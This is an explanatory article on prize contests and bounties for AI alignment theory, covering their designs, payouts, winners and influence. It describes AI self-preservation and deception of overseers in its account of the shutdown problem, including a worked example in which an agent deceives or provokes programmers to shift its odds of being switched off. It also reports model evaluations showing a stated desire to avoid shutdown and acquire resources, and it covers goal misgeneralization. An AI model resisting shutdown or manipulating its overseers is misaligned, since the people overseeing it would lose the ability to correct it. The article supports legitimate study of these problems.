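# Small prizes and bounties for problems in AI alignment theory

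## What these prizes are and which ones have been offered

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Since 2017, a handful of individuals and small organisations have offered money, mostly in sums of $500 to $100,000, to anyone who makes progress on its theoretical problems. They posted many of these offers on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked websites where much alignment theory first appears. Many of the winning answers were blog posts rather than journal papers.

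Engineers shape an AI system largely through training, in which they reward outputs they like and adjust the system until it produces more of them. The reward only approximates what they want, so a capable system can score well without doing what they intended. Correcting the system afterwards may also be difficult. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) considers an agent that maximises a utility function, which assigns a numerical score to each outcome. Such an agent will usually achieve a higher score on its current function if it keeps maximising it, so it has an incentive to stop its programmers from replacing that function with a better one.

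Some researchers work on such questions as theory, using definitions and proofs instead of experiments. Soares and colleagues said they worked this way because they wanted to understand how an agent could accept correction before anybody built one able to resist or deceive its programmers. A proof covers every agent that satisfies its assumptions, including agents that nobody has built, while an experiment shows only what one system did in the situations someone thought to try. A proof's result depends on its assumptions, though, and people argue about those a great deal. Theory also needs no computing budget, so an outsider can enter with a pencil and some free evenings. This is probably part of why people with only a little money to give have given it to this kind of work.

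### Goal misgeneralization and the shutdown problem

The AI Alignment Awards project ran two essay contests in 2022 and 2023, one on goal misgeneralization and the other on the shutdown problem.

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a trained system stays capable in new situations but pursues a goal its designers did not intend. The usual example comes from CoinRun, a 2D video game in which a character starts at the left end of a level, dodges enemies and collects a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on levels where the coin was typically at the right-hand end, then moved the coin to random places the agent could reach. The agent still ran and jumped competently, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. If it had died or got stuck on the way, that would have been an ordinary failure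 of capability.

This happens because the coin always sits at the far right of the training levels. An agent that reaches the coin also reaches the right-hand end, so good training scores can't show which of the two it has learned to pursue. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the result and found that varying the levels helps. An agent trained with coins scattered over the rightmost fifth of the level would go on to collect coins placed anywhere. But the experimenters knew beforehand which two goals the agent could confuse, and in a less artificial setting nobody might know.

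Success rates can also hide the problem. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same game, a normally trained agent got the relocated coin in 59.13% of levels, only slightly more often than a baseline agent, which got it in 55.50%. A character that just runs to the right picks up many coins because they lie in its path, and the trained agent's small lead may come only from better dodging.

The shutdown problem is the problem of designing a useful agent that neither resists nor seeks being switched off. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Shutdown problem*, pointed out that even a simple goal like bringing someone coffee implies avoiding shutdown, because an agent that is switched off can't bring the coffee. The shutdown problem is a small part of corrigibility, which is an AI system's openness to being corrected, modified or shut down by its operators. Soares and colleagues listed four properties of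 a corrigible agent. It tolerates, and preferably assists, attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least report them. It also preserves the programmers' ability to correct it even as it modifies itself or builds other systems.

They picked the shutdown button as a case small enough to write down, with no plan to attach literal buttons to real machines. Their model has three steps: the agent acts, the programmers either press the button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. The task is to find a utility function that meets five conditions:

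1. The agent has an incentive to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to cause the press.
4. It has an incentive to build sub-agents and successors only insofar as they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise it pursues its ordinary goal.

An obvious attempt is to score the agent on its ordinary goal if nobody presses the button, and to give it a fixed score *c* for shutting down if somebody does. Before the press, its expected score is (1 − *p*) × *v* + *p* × *c*, where *p* is the chance of a press and *v* is what it can score on the ordinary goal if left running. In an invented example, *v* = 100, *p* = 0.5, and the agent can give up 10 points on its ordinary goal to deceive the programmers and cut *p* to 0.1. If *c* = 0, the agent expects 50 from leaving the programmers alone and 0.9 × 90 = 81 from deceiving them,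 so it deceives them. If *c* = 200, it expects 150 from leaving them alone, but 0.1 × 90 + 0.9 × 200 = 189 from giving up the same 10 points to alarm them until *p* rises to 0.9. Soares and colleagues proved in general that, for manipulations of this kind, the agent will give up points to avoid the press if *c* is low enough and to bring it about if *c* is high enough. The second failure is arguably worse, because an agent can get itself switched off by doing harm.

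Setting *c* to 100, the amount the agent could earn by continuing to run, removes both incentives in this example. Leaving the programmers alone is then worth 100, compared with 91 for deception and 99 for provocation. But equal payoffs alone do not make the agent build obedient successors, and according to the paper, no known proposal met all five conditions.

In the comments on AI Alignment Awards' contest announcement, a researcher who had written several papers on corrigibility argued that methods with mathematical correctness proofs had mostly solved the technical side of the shutdown problem. The remaining work, in the researcher's view, was the political job of making companies use those methods. Whether a prize on the shutdown problem is well aimed depends partly on whether this is correct.

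### Contests, threshold prizes and bounties

The sponsor of a prize is the person or organization that states the problem and offers the money. Sponsors in this field have used three prize designs.

A contest awards money to the best entries received by a deadline. One example is the AI Alignment Prize, which ran for four rounds in 2017 and 2018. Its sponsors asked for technical, philosophical or strategic ideas about alignment and chose the ones they liked best. Because entries are judged against one another, a contest can pay out even when the entries are weak overall.

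A threshold prize pays only if an entry reaches a standard fixed in advance, so even the best entrant risks winning nothing. ALTER, a research organisation in Israel, offered $50,000 for a contribution to a mathematical research programme it supports. Judges were to give each finalist up to 4 points, for a maximum of 16, and the top scorer would win the prize only with a score of at least 12.

A bounty is a sum offered to whoever first solves a stated problem. In April 2025, the alignment theorists John Wentworth and David Lorell offered $500 for a proof of a conjecture about "natural latents", a kind of hidden variable in probability models. Four months later, they closed the bounty with their own proof in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, but the proof turned out to be flawed. Judging a bounty ought to be easy, because a proof is either valid or not.

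Some offers do not fit neatly into one category. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, ran what it called a contest on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of training a model to answer honestly when it has the relevant information but the people asking may not be able to check. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered at least $5,000 for any proposal that survived every counterexample already on its list, so the contest was in substance a threshold prize that many proposals could win.

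In all these designs, the funder announces the money before the work is done, or at least before it is judged. Other awards go to work that already exists. Schukraft's *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* reported prizes for entries chosen from 135 submissions and a separate $75,000 for a report that the Forecasting Research Institute had already published. The Alignment Research Center also gave four people between $1,000 and $5,000 for proposals they had made before its contest opened.

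The difference matters for judging a prize's counterfactual effect, meaning the work that would not have been done, or not so soon, without the prize. An award for a finished report cannot have caused that report. It can only encourage people who come to expect more such awards, so the sponsor has to keep giving them. The third round of the AI Alignment Prize combined the two kinds. Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) announced it in spring 2018 but accepted anything posted since 1 January that nobody had entered before, so some eligible work predated the offer.

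### The main prizes and what they paid

Most of the figures below come from the organisers' announcements. For the AI Alignment Prize, these are *Announcement AI alignment prize winners and next round* (Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano, 2018), two 2018 notices by Mowshowitz and Slepnev on the second and third rounds, and their *Announcement* on the fourth. The last row, included for scale, comes from the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*.

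| Prize | When | Design | Offered | Entries | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Alignment Prize, round 1 | Nov–Dec 2017 | Contest | $5,000 in total | Over 40 | $15,000 (6 prizes) |
| AI Alignment Prize, round 2 | Jan–Apr 2018 | Contest | At least $10,000 in total | 37 | $15,000 (5 prizes) |
| AI Alignment Prize, round 3 | Apr–Jun 2018 | Contest | At least $10,000 in total | From 12 people | $10,000 (2 prizes) |
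| AI Alignment Prize, round 4 | Jul–Dec 2018 | Contest | At least $10,000 in total | 10 | $20,000 (4 prizes) |
| AI Alignment Awards | 2022–2023 | Two contests | Up to $100,000 per prize | 118 | About $66,000 (7 prizes, 5 honourable mentions) |
| ALTER prize | 2022–2023 | Threshold prize | $50,000 | 1 | Nothing |
| Natural latents, first bounty | April 2025 | Bounty | $500 | No formal entries | Nothing to an outside solver |
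| Natural latents, second bounty | May 2025 | Bounty | $500, plus $500 if it also settled the first | No formal entries | No award announced |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | Jan–Feb 2022 | Threshold prize, many winners | $5,000–$50,000 per prize | 197 | $274,000 (32 prizes, 24 honourable mentions) |

The figures in the column of sums offered are not directly comparable, because sponsors advertise in different ways. The AI Alignment Prize announced a total, usually as a minimum, and paid more than that in three of its four rounds. AI Alignment Awards and the Alignment Research Center instead announced the largest prize a single entry could win. AI Alignment Awards advertised up to $100,000 and its top award was $16,000, while the Alignment Research Center advertised up to $50,000 and its top award was $20,000. The AI Alignment Awards announcement did warn that most prizes would fall between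 $1,000 and $20,000.

Its total is also slightly uncertain. The seven final prizes add up to $61,000. AI Alignment Awards then reported five honourable mentions of $1,000 each but listed six recipients, one unnamed. The total is $66,000 if two of them shared a prize, or $67,000 if there were six prizes. Both figures are within the $75,000 grant that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) recorded for the project.

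The latent knowledge contest paid out more than twice as much as all the other prizes in the table combined, in about two months. Proposals submitted before 14 January were a small part of the contest. Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports 30 of them, from 25 people, and $70,000 in awards.

The AI Alignment Prize paid an average of around $400 per entry in its first two rounds and $2,000 in its fourth, yet the number of entries fell by three quarters. If people had been entering mainly for the expected money, the later rounds should have drawn more of them.

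### Four levels of uptake

It is easier to find out how much a prize paid than whether anyone needed the answer. Uptake means what later work did with an answer, and its four levels are citing the answer, using its definitions or results, extending it, and testing it.

The contest problems supply examples of use, extension and testing. *CoinRun* used the training set-up from Langosco and colleagues for its own experiments. Elliott Thornley's winning entry to the shutdown contest, as summarised by AI Alignment Awards, extended the work of Soares and colleagues by proving two more general theorems, which cover agents that do not maximise expected utility. *Goal Misgeneralization* tested the original coin finding by repeating the experiment with the coin in different positions, and the finding held.

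A citation alone is much weaker evidence of influence. Authors cite earlier work to survey related research, to satisfy a reviewer or to be polite, and a paper can list half a dozen predecessors in one sentence without relying on any of them. One way to check is to ask whether any definition, proof or experiment in the later paper depends on the cited work. Counting citations can also miss real influence, particularly for blog posts, whose ideas people may pick up in conversation and use without citing them.

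A citation also counts the same whether or not the later author agreed with the work. For example, in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen describe trying to improve the error bound in the proof that had closed the first natural latents bounty. After about 20 hours they found a fatal flaw in one step, and they spent several more days confirming it.

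## The AI Alignment Prize of 2017 and 2018

The AI Alignment Prize was the earliest of these prizes and the most open. Zvi Mowshowitz and Vladimir Slepnev, who both wrote on LessWrong, organised it. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who later founded the Alignment Research Center, funded it. *Announcing the AI Alignment Prize* (Mowshowitz and Slepnev, 2017) offered $5,000 for work on aligning AI systems more intelligent than humans. It excluded general AI research and work on the dangers of existing machine learning systems, but almost anything else could qualify, including work on social, economic and political strategy. When asked, the organisers said that a paper arguing that alignment was less of a problem than people thought could also qualify.

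An entry could be any length but had to contain novel ideas and first appear online between 3 November and 31 December 2017. Entrants posted a link under the announcement or sent it by email. Early entrants could get private feedback and revise before the deadline, which gave people a reason not to delay. Without that incentive, as a commenter pointed out, the best tactic might be to wait and learn from everyone else's entries.

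The organisers said in advance that they would judge entries subjectively and that Christiano would make the final decision, and they published no scoring scheme. They could therefore reward part of an entry. In the first round they gave John Maxwell $2,000 for some intriguing philosophical ideas, while saying that they weren't fans of the overall proposal. But entrants had to guess what the judges wanted. Private feedback helped, and after the first round the organisers published a summary of the comments they had typically sent.

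### Four rounds and 17 winning entries

After the first round, Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano (2018) tripled the planned prize money and named six winners, although they had allowed for at most five. Participation then fell in every round, most sharply in the third, but the organisers paid out the most in the fourth.

| Round | Winner | Prize | Entry | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scott Garrabrant | $5,000 | *Goodhart Taxonomy* | Ways in which optimising a stand-in for a goal can fail to serve the goal |
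| 1 | Tobias Baumann | $2,000 | *Using Surrogate Goals to Deflect Threats* | An extra, harmless goal for an AI system, meant to draw threats away from what matters |
| 1 | Vanessa Kosoy | $2,000 | *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, in three parts | Proofs of how well agents perform when they learn goals from each other |
| 1 | John Maxwell | $2,000 | *Friendly AI through Ontology Autogeneration* | A safety proposal in which an AI system generates its own concepts for describing the world |
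| 1 | Alex Mennen | $2,000 | Posts on legibility to other agents and on learning the goals of simple agents | Decision problems in which agents can read one another, and the inference of an agent's goals |
| 1 | Caspar Oesterheld | $2,000 | A post and a draft paper on decision theory | The theory of rational choice that an AI system would follow if built around rewards or prediction markets |
| 2 | Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter | $5,000 | *The Alignment Problem for History-Based Bayesian Reinforcement Learners* | Possible sources of misalignment in agents that learn from reward |
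| 2 | Scott Garrabrant | $4,000 | *Robustness to Scale* and other posts | Among other things, whether a safety method still works if the system is stronger or weaker than expected |
| 2 | Stuart Armstrong | $3,000 | *Resolving human values, completely and adequately* and other posts | Ways in which human values are under-defined, with suggested workarounds |
| 2 | Vanessa Kosoy | $2,000 | *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* | Agents that pick at random among good options instead of always taking the one that scores best |
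| 2 | Alex Zhu | $1,000 | Several LessWrong posts | New framings of several alignment problems |
| 3 | Vanessa Kosoy | $7,500 | *The Learning-Theoretic AI Alignment Research Agenda* | A plan for studying alignment with the mathematics of learning, and the reasons for choosing its problems |
| 3 | Alexander Turner | $2,500 | *Worrying About the Vase: Whitelisting* and *Overcoming Clinginess in Impact Measures* | Limiting an agent's side effects with a list of permitted changes |
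| 4 | Alexander Turner | $7,500 | *Penalizing Impact via Attainable Utility Preservation* | Limiting side effects by penalising changes in what the agent could achieve |
| 4 | Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant | $7,500 | The *Embedded Agency* sequence | Problems for an agent that is itself part of the world it reasons about |
| 4 | Ryan Carey | $2,500 | *Addressing three problems with counterfactual corrigibility* | Repairs to one method of making an AI system accept correction |
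| 4 | Wei Dai | $2,500 | *Three AI Safety Related Ideas* and *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* | Weaknesses on the human side, such as values that an AI system might corrupt |

Garrabrant's first entry, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, is a good example of what the judges liked. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good guide once somebody optimises for it, and the entry separates four ways this can happen. Choosing the highest score partly selects for luck. The relationship between the measure and the goal may hold over the ordinary range but break down at the extremes. The two may share a cause, in which case raising the measure does nothing for the goal. And other people may manipulate the measure for their own ends. Mowshowitz and colleagues acknowledged that the law was already widely known, but gave the entry a prize for breaking it down in a new way.

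Turner's two prizes were for successive stages of one line of work. Whitelisting allows an agent to cause only the kinds of change on an approved list. If breaking a vase isn't on the list, the agent should avoid breaking one. But such an agent may also try to stop people from making their own changes, a fault known as clinginess, which Turner tried to fix in a second post. The fourth-round entry replaced the list with a penalty for changing the agent's own ability to achieve a range of other goals, so nobody had to list every acceptable change beforehand.

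### Who won

Fourteen people won the 17 prizes. Garrabrant, Kosoy and Turner together won eight, worth $38,000 of the $60,000 paid, although Garrabrant split one with Demski. A LessWrong summary page, *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize*, gives the total as $50,000, but its figures for the four rounds add up to $60,000.

The organisers listed winners' affiliations in the first two rounds. Eight of the 11 prizes in those rounds went to people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the Foundational Research Institute, the Future of Humanity Institute, the Australian National University or DeepMind. The three unaffiliated winners, Maxwell, Mennen and Zhu, received $5,000 of the $30,000 awarded.

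Even that may overstate how many outsiders won. In a comment on Mowshowitz and Slepnev's final notice, someone who worked on LessWrong observed that no winner seemed to have had a full-time project outside alignment. Winners either worked on alignment full time or had enough financial support to give it their full attention.

Turner replied with an exception. He developed whitelisting in his spare time, while doing research on the computational design of molecules and finishing coursework at the time of the third round. He thought about it for perhaps 5 to 10 hours a week over a few months, on walks, in the shower and in dull classes. The post on clinginess took about 13 hours: 5 to find the solution, 3 to formalise it and 5 to make it presentable. If "a few months" means three, his $2,500 prize worked out to roughly $19 to $34 an hour. The round paid $10,000 in total, an average of $833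 for each of the 12 entrants, which would be $6 to $11 an hour for the same amount of work.

But Turner had reasons besides the prize to do the work. He developed whitelisting for an application to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley, and extended it as the final project for a statistics course. He was an exception to the pattern of full-time researchers winning, but his account gives little reason to think the prize led him to the idea.

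### Whether the prize caused the work

Two winners did say that the prize had probably caused their entries. Garrabrant wrote that *Goodhart Taxonomy* had sat in a drafts folder for months, about 20 percent written, and that he probably wouldn't have finished it otherwise. He added that finishing it got him writing in public and led to the posts he had written since. If so, the first $5,000 also helped to produce work that won $4,000 in the second round. The ideas were partly older, though. When he entered, Garrabrant linked to an earlier post that had one fewer category, fewer examples and, by his account, worse presentation.

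Kosoy's testimony is the stronger of the two because she gave it after the organisers had closed the prize, when she could no longer win money from it. She thought that without the prize she would probably have written her essay on the learning-theoretic agenda much later or not at all. She was usually reluctant to publish anything without substantial theorems, but an essay felt suitable for this contest. In hindsight, she thought writing it had been the right decision regardless of the prize.

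Kosoy's explanation is more about permission than pay, and others described something similar. One reader started putting effort into alignment after seeing the first-round results and was confident that the money wasn't the reason. They guessed that the prize showed that serious researchers wanted input from amateurs. Someone else might have entered if they had realised that blog posts could count. Everitt, who had just won $5,000, agreed with an earlier winner that the recognition mattered more than the money. A clear public invitation might have achieved some of this without prize money, but readers may have believed the invitation only because there was money behind it.

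The prize also prompted work that did not win. In the first round, one entrant wrote up an idea he had been considering for several months, and another revived a blog after four years. These examples show that the prize led people to write more, but not that it led to progress on alignment.

Other people reported no effect. One commenter had considered writing more for the prize money but did no extra work. Another felt that the prize mostly rewarded people who would have done the work anyway, and had stopped thinking about it until the final notice appeared. The LessWrong employee hadn't entered because it seemed that an entry with a chance of winning would take a month.

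The organisers never tried to select for work that would not have happened without the prize. After Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) gave the top second-round prize to Everitt and Hutter, a commenter objected that their 67-page paper was already in the works and had just come out during the contest. Christiano defended the award because he wanted good alignment researchers to have plenty of money, and withholding prizes from work that would have happened anyway would only leave the money with him. He argued that it would also push every winner to make up a story about how the prize had made the difference, and nobody would be able to tell which stories were true.

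This is a good reason not to make counterfactual effect a condition of winning, but it doesn't address the objection that a contest that mostly pays established researchers for existing projects works more like a small, unpredictable grant. Christiano was content with that outcome, though some people who had hoped to enter were not.

### Why entries declined

After the third round, Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) suggested that two and a half months might be too short. They gave the fourth round five and a half months and received 10 entries. They had also begun asking for only one entry per person, so this figure is comparable to the third round's 12, which counted people, and the longer round drew slightly fewer participants. Some people had submitted several pieces in the second round, so the earlier fall from 37 entries to 12 people may overstate the drop in participation.

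Slepnev thought novelty had drawn people to the first couple of rounds and then worn off. He also thought the prize offered too little money and prestige. In his view, people wouldn't do good safety work for a chance at $5,000, but ten times the money would mostly attract bad entries. More prestige would help, but the organisers had no way to produce it.

A commenter pointed out that low prestige doesn't explain why participation fell, since the prize presumably had little to begin with. Slepnev answered that a contest with fewer entries carries less prestige, which leads to fewer entries the next time. But a smaller field also gives each entrant a better chance of winning, so numbers should level off. This may already have been happening when the organisers stopped, since the last two rounds had 12 and 10 entrants.

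One entrant's more personal explanation was that perhaps 30 people who wouldn't normally have tried alignment research had a go early on, then gave up because the winning entries looked more polished than anything they could write. The entrant had felt this way in the second round. A reader had already asked in November 2017 what chance an amateur would have if professionals entered. When a professional asked whether to stand aside for newcomers, the organisers encouraged the professional to enter.

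The sharp fall in entries came after the organisers had published two lists of mostly professional winners, so discouragement fits the timing better than a general lack of prestige does. Fading novelty also fits better, and the entry numbers can't distinguish between these two explanations. A commenter suggested surveying the applicants, which might have settled the question, but the organisers do not appear to have done so.

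Another commenter thought it was too soon to expect much. If a few exceptional people produce most of the valuable research, a new prize will go to established researchers until other talented people see money being awarded regularly and spend the time needed to compete. That could easily take more than a year. On this view, the organisers should have committed in advance to a long series of prizes, so that somebody could start a six-month project and trust that there would still be a prize when it was finished. The longer fourth round didn't test this idea, because the organisers announced each round only after judging the one before. At least one person hadn't finished an entry by the fourth deadline and was planning to submit it to a fifth round.

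### The end of the prize

Mowshowitz and Slepnev ended the prize when they announced the fourth-round winners, saying that it had stimulated a lot of good work but was not worth continuing in its current form. Slepnev had proposed stopping, and the others agreed. His main reason was that he didn't enjoy running a project that wasn't growing, and he had no good ideas for making it grow. In a reply under the notice, someone who appears to be Christiano still called the prize a good way to spend money and said its main drawback was the time it took.

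One reader proposed splitting the prize in two. A conventional award would raise the field's prestige, and a second fund would pay for any work that was good enough, minus any salary or grant the author had already received for it. That would have directed money towards people like Turner, who had no research funding during the school year. Someone replying to Turner's account questioned whether a competition suited beginners at all, arguing that they need gradual rewards more than a small chance of a large one, and suggested a flat subsidy for studying and mentoring. Others doubted that money would produce more mentors, because most people able to mentor were already doing so.

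Mowshowitz promised to write up the lessons of the prize within a month and asked readers to pester him if he didn't. They did, and one set a calendar reminder to do so. Someone later looked through his posts since January and couldn't find the write-up, and another reminder followed. The write-up seems never to have appeared.

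## The AI Alignment Awards essay contests on goal misgeneralization and shutdown

AI Alignment Awards opened its two contests in late 2022, almost four years after the AI Alignment Prize ended. It advertised far more money than the earlier prize and asked much narrower questions. The organisers based one contest on Langosco and colleagues' paper on goal misgeneralization and the other on Soares and colleagues' paper on shutdown.

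### What the contests asked for

AI Alignment Awards aimed to find people who might become good alignment researchers, make the two problems better known, and make progress on them. The organisers said their main audience was people who had never worked on alignment, though they didn't expect a newcomer to solve either problem outright. They knew of only a handful of serious attempts at these problems, so they thought many more people might have something to contribute. They also encouraged people already working on alignment to enter.

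Entries could be no longer than 500 words. The organisers wanted people to get feedback on an idea before spending a long time formalising it or running experiments, and planned to ask for longer versions of promising entries. The contest website didn't make this plan clear. A researcher who had published on corrigibility thought the project was just a 500-word essay contest and objected to the word "research" in its title, until an organiser explained the follow-up stage in the comments.

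The limit meant that entering took little work, but winning probably took more. At least three of the seven winners attached a longer document to their summary, and a fourth entry was a full research paper.

Entrants in the shutdown contest could propose a solution, define the problem more rigorously, or point out a new difficulty in designing corrigible systems. Anyone who proposed a solution had to explain how it dealt with the challenges in Soares and colleagues' paper and where it might fail. Entrants in the goal misgeneralization contest could submit new examples of the problem instead of a solution. The organisers suggested looking for an agent that learns to plan far ahead even though its training was meant to make it care only about the next 10 steps. They admitted that the prompts were very open-ended, and thought that at worst the contests could distract or confuse people.

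The advertised $100,000 was the most that an exceptional entry could win. An early version of the rules, which the organizers posted by mistake, allowed up to $500,000 in prizes for entries that reached the second round of judging. It's unclear how much money the organizers had. Open Philanthropy recorded a grant of $75,000 over 18 months, which would not have covered even one $100,000 prize. But it updated that figure in January 2024, after the contests had finished, so the original grant may have been larger.

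### 118 entries and seven final prizes

The organisers moved the deadline from 1 March to 1 May 2023 and announced the results on 13 July. They received 118 submissions, more than the AI Alignment Prize drew in any of its rounds. Four people judged the first round, and Nate Soares, Richard Ngo and John Wentworth judged the second. Some machine learning researchers had criticised the second-round panel for lacking senior people from their field.

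For each winner, AI Alignment Awards published a summary of the entry and a comment from one judge.

| Contest | Winner | Prize | Kind of answer | Judge who commented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal misgeneralization | Thane Ruthenis | $11,000 | Mathematical framework | Wentworth |
| Goal misgeneralization | Pedro Afonso Oitavén de Sousa | $6,000 | Proposed training method | Ngo |
| Goal misgeneralization | Paul de Font-Reaulx | $5,000 | Proposed research direction | Wentworth |
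| Shutdown problem | Elliott Thornley | $16,000 | Theorems and a proposed training method | Soares |
| Shutdown problem | Maximilian Snyder | $11,000 | Impossibility theorem | Soares |
| Shutdown problem | Ethan Perez, Sam Ringer, Kamile Lukosiute and Karina Nguyen | $6,000 | Experiments | Ngo |
| Shutdown problem | Elliot Nelson | $6,000 | Proposed incentive for shutting down | Ngo |

The goal misgeneralization winners received $22,000 of the $61,000 in final prizes, and the shutdown winners received $39,000. Five honourable mentions went to six people: Ram Bharadwaj and an unnamed person for goal misgeneralization, and Daniel Eth, Leon Lang, Ross Nordby and Jan Betley for shutdown.

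The organisers had reserved prizes above $20,000 for exceptional submissions. The largest prize they awarded was $16,000, which suggests that the judges didn't consider any submission exceptional.

### Proposals the judges only partly believed in

Ruthenis started from the idea that a trained system often learns to pursue something upstream of its intended goal. The standard comparison is human evolution, which favoured people who passed on their genes, and people ended up loving their children. Similarly, in the coin game, running to the right is upstream of getting the coin. Ruthenis offered a mathematical framework for these upstream correlates and sketched how to formalise a further complication, which is that each value a system learns may depend on the values it already has. In that case, nobody can predict the end result without working through every step. Engineers might be able to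 use a better version of the framework to set up training that produces the values they want.

Ruthenis gave two reasons why this might not work. The process may be so sensitive to random noise that no model could predict it. Even a perfect version would settle only the system's basic urges, which the system might revise once it began to reflect on them. Wentworth agreed that the proposal "isn't particularly promising", but thought it showed an unusually strong grasp of one part of the problem that people tend to miss. He was praising the entrant more than the proposal, which makes sense because the contest was partly a search for talent.

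De Font-Reaulx considered a system capable enough to bring about almost any outcome. People can't tell it how they feel about every possible outcome, so it has to predict many of their preferences, and bad predictions could be catastrophic. But people predict each other's preferences all the time, including about things nobody has considered before. De Font-Reaulx thought they could do this because values form a hierarchy, in which someone wants one thing because they believe it leads to another. If you know a friend wants an umbrella to stay dry, you can guess they would accept a raincoat. A system that learned this structure could work out preferences nobody had told it about, whereas a method that only collects more samples of preferences could never be a complete solution.

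The entry acknowledged that it offered no solution anyone could put into practice and that it relied on empirical claims that could easily be false, such as how well people predict each other's values. Wentworth, who judged the entry, found the central idea interesting and new to him, but said the paper did little to develop it technically. He compared it to a Bayes net, a diagram that breaks a complicated probability distribution into simple dependencies, and suggested that something similar for goals and the means to them would be useful. A reader pointed out that the computer scientist Yoav Shoham had already worked on a formalism of this kind, so the idea may not have been new to the literature.

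Oitavén de Sousa's entry described a way to check an agent while training it. The method treats the agent's world model, utility function and decision-making as one large circuit, then builds a series of simpler circuits, ending with one small enough to analyse exhaustively. It divides each circuit and the next simpler one into small matching pieces and tests whether each pair agrees. If every pair does, conclusions about the smallest circuit carry over to the full agent, provided each piece keeps receiving the kinds of input it has received before. Training would improve both the agent and the simpler circuits that explain it, with the aim of showing that the agent does well in situations much more varied than its training data.

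According to the entry, this looked like a hard optimisation problem that the usual training algorithm might not solve. The method also needs an agent with an identifiable world model and utility function, and it rules out any agent it can't explain. Ngo called the submission rough but thought some of its ideas could be promising, especially simplifying circuits.

In the shutdown contest, Nelson tried to make an agent value shutdown for the information it brings. An agent that learns from reward can benefit from an action that earns reward directly or teaches it something useful. Suppose that after a shutdown the overseers correct the agent's beliefs about its objective and then perhaps run it again. An agent that is unsure of its objective could expect to do better after the correction, and might even accept reduced capabilities in exchange. Most of this incentive disappears if the agent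 is certain of its objective, because it then has nothing to learn from the correction.

Nelson listed several difficulties, including that an agent might trick its overseers into believing it had revised its beliefs. Ngo said the plan would probably require ways to find out what powerful models believe, though he thought it was a step towards formalising the incentives of an agent that expects people to modify it. Another difficulty is that an agent that gains from shutdown may have a reason to cause one, which the third of Soares and colleagues' five conditions forbids.

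Thornley's entry, which won the largest prize, combined its theorems with a plan to train agents to have no preference about when they shut down. Soares praised it for breaking the shutdown problem into more specific assumptions and asking which of them a designer could weaken. He also wanted a much shorter version and a deeper look at what happens when an agent violates the standard axioms of expected utility.

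### An existing paper among the winners

Perez, Ringer, Lukosiute and Nguyen won with an existing paper about using language models to write tests for language models. Paying people to write such tests is slow, and suitable data doesn't always exist. The researchers had models generate 154 datasets, and crowdworkers who checked the results agreed with 90 to 100 percent of the labels. In these tests, larger models were more likely to repeat back a user's preferred answer and expressed a greater desire to acquire resources and preserve their goals. More training on human feedback also made models express a greater desire to avoid being shut down.

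The paper supplied data on a problem that the other winners treated in theory. But a model that says it would rather stay on when asked has not resisted an attempt to switch it off. Ngo acknowledged that the specific tests were limited, but valued the early work on automating them and the question of how model size and human feedback affect the results.

The contest rules allowed work that people also planned to submit to conferences or journals, so the entry was eligible. The chance of a prize probably did little to motivate a project of this size. Perez was also an adviser to the contest project, so the organisers divided the $6,000 among the other three.

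### Snyder's impossibility result

Readers can check Snyder's argument by hand, whereas most of the other winning entries called for a judgement about whether an idea would lead anywhere. *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* (Audere, 2023) gives the full argument and appeared on LessWrong on 2 May 2023, the day after the contest closed. Audere is evidently Snyder's username, as the post opens with the text of the winning summary.

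The proof concerns an agent that pursues some ordinary goal, measured by a utility function, and an event P that its designers want it to be indifferent to, such as its own shutdown. It shows that the agent can't always satisfy both of these conditions:

- **Sane pure bets:** if two actions make P equally likely, the agent prefers the one with the higher expected utility.
- **Weak indifference:** if one action has higher expected utility than another when P happens, and also when P doesn't happen, the agent prefers it, whatever either action does to the probability of P.

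The pure bets condition requires the agent to be competent whenever P isn't at stake. Weak indifference prevents it from giving up utility to influence P. An agent that turns down an action that would leave it better off whether or not P holds is in effect giving up utility to make P more or less likely.

Here is an invented example with four actions. The last column is the probability of P times the utility if P happens, plus the probability of no P times the utility if it doesn't.

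| Action | Probability of P | Utility if P | Utility if not P | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 1 | 11 | 2.0 |
| B | 0.1 | 0 | 10 | 9.0 |
| C | 0.1 | 20 | 7 | 8.3 |
| D | 0.9 | 19 | 6 | 17.7 |

A pays one point more than B whether or not P happens, so weak indifference ranks A over B. B and C make P equally likely, and B has the higher expected utility, so the pure bets condition ranks B over C. C pays one point more than D in both cases, so weak indifference ranks C over D. A and D make P equally likely, and the pure bets condition ranks D over A. The agent therefore prefers A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A. Whichever action it picks, it prefers another, so somebody could keep charging it a small fee to swap indefinitely.

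An ordinary utility maximiser avoids the circle by violating weak indifference, because it chooses according to the last column. It chooses D over C, which raises the chance of P from 0.1 to 0.9 but gives up a point whether or not P occurs. It also chooses B over A, giving up a point to lower the chance of P. If P is shutdown, the same agent will give up points to cause it or to prevent it, depending on which bets are available.

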